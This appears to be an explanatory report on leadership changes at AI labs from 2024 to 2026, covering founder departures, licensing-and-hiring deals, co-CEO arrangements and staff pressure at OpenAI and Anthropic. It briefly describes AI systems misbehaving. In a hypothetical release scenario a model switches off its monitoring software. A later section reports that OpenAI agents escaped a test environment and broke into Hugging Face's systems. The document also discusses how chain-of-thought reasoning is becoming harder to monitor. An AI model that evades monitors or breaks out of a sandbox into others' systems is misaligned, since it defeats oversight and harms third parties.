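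So the lab's valuation rose while its founders were leaving, though this doesn't show that the departures helped or even that they did no harm. In January, Keegan had mentioned a possible valuation of $50 billion. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automatically written news item, reported that talks at that price had since broken down. Investors may have valued the lab lower because of its losses, or they may just have thought $50 billion was too much. The item also said the lab planned to release the weights of a second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small, later in November.

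Investors have kept backing well-known researchers who leave large companies. In early December 2026, Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for the start-up Discovery Loop. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, which summarised a Financial Times report, the company had 43 employees, and its founders included several other former senior Google staff.

### Hiring the founders without buying the company

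SSI and Thinking Machines Lab lost people one or a few at a time. A large company can also take a start-up's founders and most of its researchers in a single licensing-and-hiring deal.

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays for all of the start-up's shares. Employees with vested shares receive part of the price, and the buyer usually replaces their unvested shares with its own or pays for them later. If the deal is large, the buyer must notify competition authorities and wait for their review, which can take months.

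In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a large company first pays a start-up for the right to use its technology. The licence is normally non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology itself. The large company then offers jobs to the founders and researchers it wants, and the start-up agrees not to sue over losing them. Next, the start-up's board decides how much of the fee to pay out to shareholders and how much to keep. The large company doesn't have to take on the start-up's other employees, customers or debts.

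A hypothetical example shows what this can cost an employee the buyer does not hire. She owns 0.1% of a start-up in vested shares and expects another 0.1% to vest. If the buyer pays $1 billion for the whole company, she gets $1 million at once and probably another $1 million over time (ignoring any right investors have to be paid first). If the buyer instead spends $400 million on pay for the 20 people it hires and $600 million on a licence, and the start-up gives the whole fee to its shareholders, she gets $600,000. Her unvested shares are then in a company that has lost its founders and paid out the fee, and they may never be worth anything.

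#### Inflection, 2024

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, the former OpenAI director. Inflection made a chatbot called Pi, raised about $1.5 billion and was valued at $4 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff of about 70. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI.

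Microsoft reportedly paid around $650 million, about $620 million of it to license Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Hoffman said every investor would do well, and press reports put their returns at 1.1 to 1.5 times their investment. They had invested more than twice Microsoft's fee, so the rest of those returns would have had to come from Inflection's unspent money or the value of the shares investors kept.

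Inflection survived under a new chief executive, Sean White, and kept its models, Pi and a handful of the original staff. It began selling AI systems to businesses and gave up competing to train the most capable models. Britain's competition authority decided it could treat the deal as a merger because Microsoft had obtained the team and its know-how, even though Microsoft had bought no shares. The authority then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

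Suleyman's division released a preview of its first large language model, MAI-1, in August 2025. It debuted in 13th place on LMArena, a ranking in which users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. This was a modest result for a team that had cost $650 million, but Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had until that autumn restricted how far Microsoft could pursue AGI on its own, so the ranking isn't a clear measure of the team's ability.

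#### Windsurf, 2025

Windsurf made a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion, but OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired on 11 July 2025. The same day, Google announced that it was hiring about 40 people from Windsurf, including its chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their researchers. Google's $2.4 billion payment covered a non-exclusive licence and the new employees' compensation, but Google took no shares in Windsurf.

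About half of the money reportedly went to investors, who got back several times the roughly $240 million they had put in. Much of the rest went to the people Google hired. Most of Windsurf's 250 or so employees stayed behind. On Friday morning they had expected to share in a $3 billion sale, but many who had joined in the past year got nothing because none of their shares had vested.

Jeff Wang, Windsurf's head of business, became interim chief executive and spent the weekend negotiating with Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin. On Monday Cognition announced that it was buying what remained of Windsurf, including the product, the brand, the customers and about 210 employees. Windsurf's revenue was then about $82 million a year. Cognition promised that every employee would share in the proceeds and that their shares would vest early. Three weeks later it laid off 30 of them and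 offered the others nine months' pay to leave.

Both parts of Windsurf did well afterwards, at least by the measures outsiders can see. Google launched a coding tool called Antigravity in November 2025, with Mohan among its leaders. Investors valued Cognition at $48 billion in September 2026, and it was considering a new round at $70 billion to $80 billion (Dina, 2026, *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation*). But Cognition had Devin before it bought Windsurf, and demand for coding agents grew greatly as the underlying models improved. Outsiders can't say how much of Cognition's value came from Windsurf, let alone how much more Windsurf would have been worth with Mohan still in charge.

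Windsurf's remaining staff had a product that hundreds of businesses paid for, and they knew how to sell and maintain it. Inflection had spent most of its money on training models, and it had to find another business once the people who trained them had gone. Two deals are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that a start-up may cope better with losing key staff if it already has a product that sells. Employees thinking of joining a start-up might reasonably ask whether it has one.

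Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024, and Nvidia agreed to one with the chip designer Groq in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion. Such deals weaken the link between investors' interests and those of ordinary staff. A founder who leaves a start-up for a rival normally reduces the value of the investors' holdings, so they have good reason to object. If the rival pays investors several times what they put in, they may help the founder leave.

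### All of xAI's co-founders leave

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 other people, all of whom have since left. Most were researchers from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that six of the 12 founders (Musk and his 11 co-founders) had left by 11 February 2026, and that nine of the 11 co-founders had left by mid-March. The last two had left by 28 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Toby Pohlen's departure date comes from AI Directory, a less established source.

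| Co-founder | Left xAI | Role, background or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Oversaw infrastructure; joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Former Google engineer |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Cited his health |
| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | Led the reasoning team |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Co-inventor of Adam, a standard method for training neural networks |
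| Toby Pohlen | 26 February 2026 | Former DeepMind engineer |
| Zihang Dai | March 2026 | Former Google researcher |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 | Oversaw image generation |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Led pretraining |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | Close aide to Musk |

The first four left over about a year and a half, which is not unusual for a start-up whose engineers have plenty of other offers. The other seven left in less than seven weeks, starting a week after SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion.

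Musk wrote in February that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people", and in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up" (Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026)). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the seven resigned and how many he pushed out. If he pushed out most of them, the episode is better evidence of his control over the company than of their bargaining power. It would also mean he thought xAI could do without the people who built it. But a chief executive who has just lost his whole founding team has an obvious reason to say that their work needed redoing.

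The company, by then part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, as Hiscott and colleagues reported, so it could still produce a new model four months after the last co-founder left. But work on a large model begins long before its release, and Kroiss had run pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, until March. Grok 4.5 may therefore reflect a good deal of work by people who had already left. Later models should reflect less of that work, but they will also depend on SpaceX's money and computing power and on whatever Musk changed in the rebuilding.

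### The head of Alibaba's Qwen team

Researchers at large Chinese companies have been leaving too. Lin Junyang had led Qwen, the family of AI models made by the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, since 2022. Anyone can download many of these models, and people have done so more than a billion times, according to Caixin Global (2026). In 2025, aged 32, Lin became Alibaba's youngest employee at his senior rank.

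He resigned on 3 March 2026, the day after his team released a set of small Qwen 3.5 models. He announced his resignation on X in the early hours of 4 March, writing "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." He gave no reason. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* reported that Yu Bowen, who led Qwen's post-training, left the same day.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke to the Qwen staff at an emergency meeting about 12 hours after Lin's post (Cheng, in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*). This was an unusually quick response to one engineer's resignation for a company with more than 100,000 employees. Wu soon told staff that he had accepted Lin's resignation and that Zhou Jingren, Lin's superior, would keep running the lab.

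Lin left while the lab was planning to reorganise its model teams, according to TechNode (2026). In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) suggested that Lin may have left because Alibaba had apparently put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, though Willison had not confirmed the appointment. A dispute over the reorganisation is plausible, and would resemble the argument about who ran research at OpenAI before Anthropic's founders left, but neither Lin nor Alibaba has said there was one.

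The reorganisation also makes it difficult to judge what Alibaba lost. If a later Qwen model disappoints, the cause could be the new structure, the loss of Yu, or the loss of Hui Binyuan, a coding specialist who left in January. According to a timeline from Caixin Global (2026), Zhou Chang, an earlier technical leader, left for Alibaba's rival ByteDance in 2024. Qwen's reputation grew after his departure. The billion downloads don't measure the loss either, because a running total can only rise, and people will still be downloading models that Lin's team built long after he has gone.

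## Dividing the chief executive's job, 2024 to 2026

Losing a chief executive, like losing a head of research, hurts a company less if somebody else can already do the job. Companies sometimes split the top post to prepare for such a loss or respond to one. Stability AI put two people in charge after its founder resigned in March 2024. OpenAI hired a second "CEO" in 2025 to run its products while Altman kept the main job. How much a split protects a company depends on what each person can decide alone and who makes the final decision when they disagree.

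### Four arrangements

Co-CEOs usually each run part of the company, and neither can overrule the other, so disputes they can't resolve go to the board. Sharing the title can spare a board from choosing between two people who want the job, a choice OpenAI's founders could not agree on in 2017. The arrangement is less useful when decisions are urgent. The German software company SAP appointed co-CEOs in October 2019 and returned to a single CEO the following April, saying the pandemic called for swift action and a very clear leadership structure.

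A company can instead have different people serve as chief executive and chair of the board. The chair sets the board's agenda and leads its meetings, and the chief executive runs the company. The chair usually cannot reverse the chief executive's orders. If the two disagree, the whole board votes, and the chair normally has one vote, like every other director. OpenAI has worked this way since Taylor became chairman in November 2023.

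A divisional chief executive is a senior manager who reports to the group chief executive. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind under Sundar Pichai, and Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI under Satya Nadella. The group chief executive settles disputes between divisions and can replace their heads.

An interim CEO has the full legal powers of the office until the board finds a permanent successor. But one who comes from finance or from outside the company may have to rely on a technical leader who understands the work much better, and may not dare to overrule that person. Emmett Shear had all the formal authority he needed at OpenAI in November 2023, but it was of little use once the senior researchers had sided with Altman. Nvidia's board made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim CEO when Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).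 The board had reinstated Huang by 23 November, when Scripps News published *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026).

### Stability AI's interim co-CEOs

Stability AI is the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive and as a director on 22 March 2024, saying he wanted to work on decentralised AI. The board appointed Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer, as interim co-CEOs.

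Mostaque's stated reason for resigning was probably not the only one. Coatue, one of his main investors, had urged him to resign the previous autumn. Robin Rombach, who led the research behind Stable Diffusion, had left with several colleagues days earlier, and the company was spending far more than it earned. These departures put pressure on the board, but staff had not petitioned it or threatened to leave together. When OpenAI's directors faced a staff revolt in November 2023, they replaced one interim CEO with another and did not split the post.

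Wong and Laforte knew different halves of the company, which made them a sensible pair to run it for a few months. Stability did not explain how they would settle a disagreement. The board was the obvious body to do it, but Mostaque, whose job they were sharing, wrote after resigning that his shares still gave him control of the board. If he was right, he could have made the final decision.

In April the company cut about a tenth of its staff. In June it released the weights of a new image model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which many users thought drew people badly. On 25 June, about three months after Mostaque resigned, new investors put in $80 million and Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual-effects company Weta Digital, became sole chief executive. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, became executive chairman.

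Three months is too little time to judge the pair's performance, and they inherited a company that was short of cash and had just lost its best-known researchers. Rombach and other former colleagues founded a competitor, Black Forest Labs, that August. A second chief executive could not make up for the loss of these researchers, because Stability had depended on them at least as much as on Mostaque.

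### OpenAI's chief executive of Applications

On 7 May 2025 Altman told staff that Fidji Simo, an OpenAI director who ran Instacart, would become CEO of Applications. He had meant to wait a few weeks, but the news had leaked. He wrote in the message, which OpenAI (2025) published, that he would "remain the CEO of OpenAI" and that Simo would report to him. Her division would combine the business and operational teams that turned research into products. Research, Compute and Safety Systems would keep reporting directly to Altman, who said he would give them more of his attention.

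Altman explained the change to journalists that August. "I can't run four companies," he said, according to techyes, adding that it was an open question whether he could run one. Simo started work the same month. Сизов (2026) wrote in *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and Kevin Weil, who ran products, began reporting to her.

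Simo's job was therefore large, but she was a divisional chief executive, not a co-CEO. She could decide how to sell a model or what ChatGPT should look like, but she could not tell the researchers to finish a model sooner or the safety team to approve it. Almost everything her division sold came from teams that answered to Altman.

Altman changed the division of work again in late March 2026. He gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. Safety moved into the research organisation under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security went to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI also renamed Simo's division "AGI Deployment".

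Moving the safety team undid an important part of the 2025 arrangement. Until March, a safety leader who thought a model was unsafe could object directly to Altman. Afterwards the objection went first to Chen, who had competing aims because he was also responsible for producing the models. The move also brought safety researchers closer to the people doing the training, which may have helped them in other ways.

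Simo went on medical leave about ten days later because of a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that affects heart rate and blood flow. She expected to be away for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) quotes her telling staff that she had postponed medical tests and new treatments throughout her time at OpenAI to avoid missing a day of work.

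Her memo divided the job among four people. Brockman took over products. Friar, Jason Kwon (by then chief strategy officer) and Denise Dresser (the chief revenue officer) shared business and operations. Dresser also took on most of the old duties of Lightcap, who moved to "special projects" and reported to Altman. Weil left OpenAI later that month.

On 15 May OpenAI made Brockman's control of product strategy official, though it still expected Simo to return and said she had worked with him on the changes, according to Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). Brockman put Thibault Sottiaux, who had led the coding tool Codex, in charge of the main products. Nick Turley moved from ChatGPT to business products, and Ashley Alexander took over consumer products, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build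 an "agentic future"*.

Simo, who had run the division for less than eight months before her leave, did not return. On 9 July she announced that her recovery would take longer than she had hoped and that she would become a part-time adviser, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026). Brockman, Friar and Kwon divided her responsibilities. *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not plan to replace her and that CNBC's sources now considered Brockman second-in-command.

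Brockman gained more power in August, when Lightcap and Dresser left. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that he phoned Dresser himself to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending. Dali Rajic, from the cybersecurity company Wiz, replaced her. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described Brockman as "a founder in founder mode", while another called the departures an overdue clearing-out of weak managers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary on a report in The Verge, concluded that Altman was still chief executive but that Brockman now ran daily operations.

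People who could argue for a delay on safety grounds also left. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety team when it still reported to Altman, left that summer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that the research leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, since the Financial Times also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for those risks.

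OpenAI had reorganised close to six times in 2026 by mid-August, and executives were competing for Altman's attention, according to 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), relaying the Financial Times. One anonymous source claimed that Simo was still directing things from behind the scenes, to which OpenAI replied that she was doing her job as an adviser. Anonymous complaints during a round of departures deserve some caution, but the competition for Altman's attention is easy to believe, because managers have good reason to lobby anyone who settles every dispute between divisions.

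By December, Brockman was the one telling staff what to prioritize. In a memo, he made "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner, the company's main measure of success and asked staff to plan around six months instead of two years. He still promised to fund long-term bets and frontier reasoning models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*.

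Simo left because she was ill, so her departure is not evidence that the arrangement had failed. OpenAI coped with her absence quickly, mainly because Brockman was available and knew the company. But OpenAI had hired Simo because one person could not run everything, and within a year it had given much of her job to Brockman, who already ran data centre construction and had just taken over security.

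### Research on co-CEOs

Management researchers have mostly studied co-CEOs at listed companies outside AI. *Who's in Charge Here?* (2015), by Ryan Krause, Richard Priem and Leonard Love, used 71 pairs at listed American companies to examine whether it mattered if one co-CEO was more powerful than the other. The old management principle of unity of command holds that people work best when they answer to one boss, which suggests that two equally powerful chiefs would cause confusion.

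The results broadly supported that principle. Companies did better as the gap in power between the co-CEOs widened, but performance declined again when the gap became very large. A moderate gap may let one person settle arguments while the other still has enough standing to object. With a very large gap, the company may be paying a second chief executive who has too little power to do much.

At Salesforce, the gap in power between the co-chief executives may have been too wide. Co-founder Marc Benioff shared the title with Keith Block from 2018 to 2020 and with Bret Taylor, now OpenAI's chairman, from 2021 to January 2023. Benioff also chaired the board during both periods, and he stayed when Block and Taylor left.

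A 2022 article in Harvard Business Review, *Is It Time to Consider Co-CEOs?*, is more favorable. Marc Feigen, Michael Jenkins and Anton Warendh found 87 companies that had been led by co-CEOs among about 2,200 in two large share indexes between 1996 and 2020. Under the pairs, these companies returned an average of 9.5% a year to shareholders, compared with 6.9% for the relevant index. The pairs lasted roughly five years, in which time $100 would have grown to about $157 at the higher rate and $140 at the lower one.

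That is a large difference, but it is weak evidence that sharing the job helped. Nearly 60% of the companies beat their index. If each had an even chance of doing so, luck alone would produce a majority that large about one time in 20. Boards are also more likely to appoint co-CEOs when they have two strong candidates who get on well, and a company with two such people might have done well under either of them. Boards may also end the arrangement when results worsen, so that some of the bad years that follow count against a single successor.

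The same problem affects the 2015 study. A successful founder nearing retirement might share the title with a younger colleague, which would create a gap in power at a company that was already thriving. Matteo Arena, Stephen Ferris and Emre Unlu found in *It Takes Two* (2011) that companies with co-CEOs had less independent boards, among other differences. They suggested that the two chiefs might monitor each other when directors did not.

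Newer appointments won't settle the question soon. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, named Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia co-CEOs in September 2025. Its founder, Larry Ellison, chairs the board, is chief technology officer and owns around 40% of the shares, so he can settle any argument between them. Oracle's results will therefore reflect his influence as much as the co-CEO arrangement.

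### A disagreement over a release

Suppose a lab has finished a new model, and its product and research chiefs can't agree on when to release it. The product chief wants to release it on Monday, a week before a rival's launch. The research chief wants four more weeks, because in tests the model twice switched off the software that was monitoring it.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What happens on Monday |
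|---|---|---|
| The two chiefs are co-CEOs | The other directors | Depends on whether a release needs both signatures |
| Separate chair and chief executive | The chief executive, to whom both report | Whatever the chief executive prefers, unless the board steps in |
| The product chief is a divisional chief executive | The group chief executive | Whatever the group chief executive prefers |
| An interim CEO beside the research chief | The interim CEO | Probably a delay |

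When co-CEOs disagree about releasing a model, the outcome depends largely on who has the authority to approve it, which the company may never have put in writing. If both must approve a release, the research chief can block it by refusing to sign. If each controls their own half of the company and releases belong to the product half, the product chief can release the model before the directors can meet. A company that appoints co-CEOs should settle the rule in advance, when nobody knows which side it will favour.

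A separate chair cannot stop the release by themselves, but can call the directors together over the weekend. The research chief can then approach the chair if the chief executive sides with the product chief. This helps only if the chair is willing to listen to a manager who is bypassing the chief executive.

In a company with divisions, the result of a safety objection to a release may depend on who supervises safety. At OpenAI before March 2026, Simo and the head of safety would each have argued their case to Altman. After the reorganisation, Chen could have dropped the objection before Altman heard it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could still halt the release, though Not For Private Gain describes the committee as "supposedly" having this power.

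OpenAI made a similar choice about training in the summer of 2026, when it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run to check how its models were behaving and test stronger safeguards. Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right" mattered more than any company's momentum, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. A single chief executive can therefore choose caution, but a different one could have continued the run.

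An interim CEO is in the weakest position to overrule the research chief. They may not be able to judge the test results, and if they release the model and the research chief resigns in protest, the board loses its technical leader while still looking for a permanent CEO. They could still lawfully release it, and if they hoped to get the permanent job, the prospect of a good quarter's sales might tempt them to.

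Dividing the chief executive's job can make a company more or less vulnerable to a departure, depending on whether each leader can do the other's work. Suppose each of two leaders has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the other. If either could run the whole company, it is left without a leader only when both leave, which has a 1% chance. If they do different work and nobody has learned to do both, the company is in trouble when either leaves. The chance of that is 19%, nearly double the 10% risk of depending on one leader.

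Having a separate chair barely changes these odds, because most chairs could not run the company for long. A good chair can still make sure that someone else is ready to run it. An interim CEO fills the empty post but often leaves the company more dependent on its technical leader than before.

The calculation also assumes that Altman and Brockman would leave for unrelated reasons. Brockman could probably run OpenAI for some time if Altman fell ill, as he took over Simo's products when she fell ill. But if the board dismissed Altman, Brockman might leave too. He resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in November 2023, when he ran much less of the company. Directors who wanted to remove Altman again would need to find out beforehand whether Brockman would stay, and they could hardly ask him without alerting Altman.

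## Staff pressure on management at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic pressed management several times in 2026 without asking for anyone's removal. They argued in internal messages, signed petitions, talked to reporters and sometimes resigned. Complaints from staff seem to have changed how Greg Brockman spent his own money, even though he became OpenAI's second most powerful executive that year. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, and they replied that they had been doing their jobs.

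### Brockman's political donations

The argument with Brockman was about Leading the Future, a super PAC formed in 2025 to elect supporters of the AI industry. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI or limits on new data centres, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The group said Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

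The couple paid the first $25 million. Some OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, who ran global affairs, about OpenAI's relationship with the group. Brockman had said that he was giving in a personal capacity. The distinction was real, but a politician who saw the name of OpenAI's president on the donation might still attribute it to the company.

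On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post on the subject, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), a Semafor report that drew on internal Slack messages. In the published version, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views" and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations.

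Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time", but never announced this publicly. The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

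The employees had therefore persuaded the company to distance itself publicly, and had won at least a pause in the donations. Some wanted to go further, and in July they pledged more than $200,000 in total to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. This was only about 1% of what the Brockmans had already given, but the pledges came after Brockman's message, so these employees evidently cared about the election as well as OpenAI's reputation.

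Lovely's headline says that employees "forced" Brockman to back down, which may be a little strong. Leading the Future had expected his second payment in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not arrived by the end of March, well before the meeting with Lehane, so he may already have had doubts. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an obvious interest in claiming a victory. Brockman's own message is better evidence, because he said he regretted the effect on staff.

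It was also a fairly small concession. The money was the Brockmans' own, so OpenAI lost no contract or product. Leading the Future had received $50 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and could keep campaigning without the Brockmans.

### Researchers and company policy

Employees also wanted OpenAI to support regulation. Researchers and other staff said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

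An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was good but that what "ultimately drives our policy positions" was the technology and how fast it was advancing. Sources close to the companies said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it to their advantage. All three accounts could be partly true, since an executive who already expects a law to pass loses little by agreeing with researchers who want one.

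Curi's evidence that researchers have power comes largely from people with a reason to say so. Employees like to think they changed management's mind. An unnamed source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, but a frustrated negotiator might say that about any company that had changed its position. An unnamed White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

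The claim is still plausible because the best researchers are hard to replace. Competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi reported that many have favourable vesting schedules, so they lose less money by leaving. Fairly loose company rules also let them criticise their employers on X. An unnamed OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to put safety first and accept regulation to keep such people.

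Staff at several companies signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, named after the idea that labs should control how fast they develop their most capable models. It gathered more than 1,000 signatures. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter that the three dismissed researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published in October, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed. This is about half the number who signed the letter to OpenAI's board in 2023, when the company was much smaller. OpenAI paused training that summer, but this is weak evidence of the petition's influence, because the company also had worrying behaviour in its own models to investigate.

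Anthropic's managers faced similar pressure. Curi reported that researchers there complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the two clashed earlier in the year. Unlike Google's staff, Anthropic's researchers wanted their leaders to keep a position the company had already taken publicly.

By early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there then endorsed his concerns. Their support is in some ways more striking than his resignation, because they still had managers to offend when they put their names to criticism of a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Curi did not report any change in Anthropic's practices in response.

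### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's inquiry into a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR published a detailed report in late August.

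Korbak and Balesni also worked on monitorability, meaning how well developers can check a model's reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Checking this text becomes less useful if it stops reflecting what the model is really doing, or if developers build models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers nobody can read. Korbak had been trying to find out why the chain of thought had become harder to monitor in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep monitorability from getting worse.

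Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing," which the petition made popular. All three had called publicly in September for labs to pace themselves or had drawn attention to safety concerns.

#### The researchers' account

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety had called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. He said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

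Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access to the executive's account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox, and she clicked on a sensitive one by mistake. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

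Balesni had been discussing monitorability with people outside OpenAI. The three wrote in their letter that he coordinated this with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

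They published the letter on 8 October and addressed it to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. In it they denied being the source of an article in The Information about less monitorable designs in OpenAI's new models, and said the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them.

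Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They also asked it not to make its models any harder to monitor while it relied on monitoring for safety, and to set clear written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. They ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that employees had posted in 2023 to get Altman back.

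#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published their letter, OpenAI gave reporters an internal memo by one of its research leaders, who praised the three for their contributions to AI safety and wrote that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The research leader added that OpenAI had always encouraged staff to raise concerns and did not dismiss people for it. The research leader also agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relayed TechCrunch's reporting.

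An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that an investigation had revealed a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. The company would not tell TechCrunch which policies the three had broken. On 9 October OpenAI wrote on X that they had committed a "significant breach of trust". It said it agreed with them about preserving the ability to monitor frontier models and was still investing heavily in it.

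#### Weighing the two accounts

Both accounts may be true. The three may have broken OpenAI's rules on information while doing what they understood to be safety work. If so, whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the rules were at the time and whether OpenAI enforced them as strictly against other people. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge either.

According to the letter, OpenAI's policies for the Hugging Face inquiry "were being developed in real time". It would be harsh to dismiss Korbak for breaking a rule that did not exist when he spoke to METR. But he also could not point to a clear rule that allowed what he did, and the letter says only that he "made every effort" to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

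The accounts conflict more directly about METR. Korbak said METR was the reason he was given, while Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Without a written explanation to Korbak, it is unclear whether the company had other reasons that it did not explain to him or preferred not to repeat in public what it had told him in private.

OpenAI's accusation, like the one its directors made against Altman in 2023, is serious and almost impossible to assess. The company has a better reason to be vague than the directors had, because three former employees have more privacy to lose than a famous chief executive, and describing the information involved might reveal it. Still, researchers who do not know exactly what led to the dismissals may decide that it is safest to stop talking to outside evaluators. That would be a loss even if every dismissal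 was justified. OpenAI could prevent much of this by publishing the rules, without discussing the three employees.

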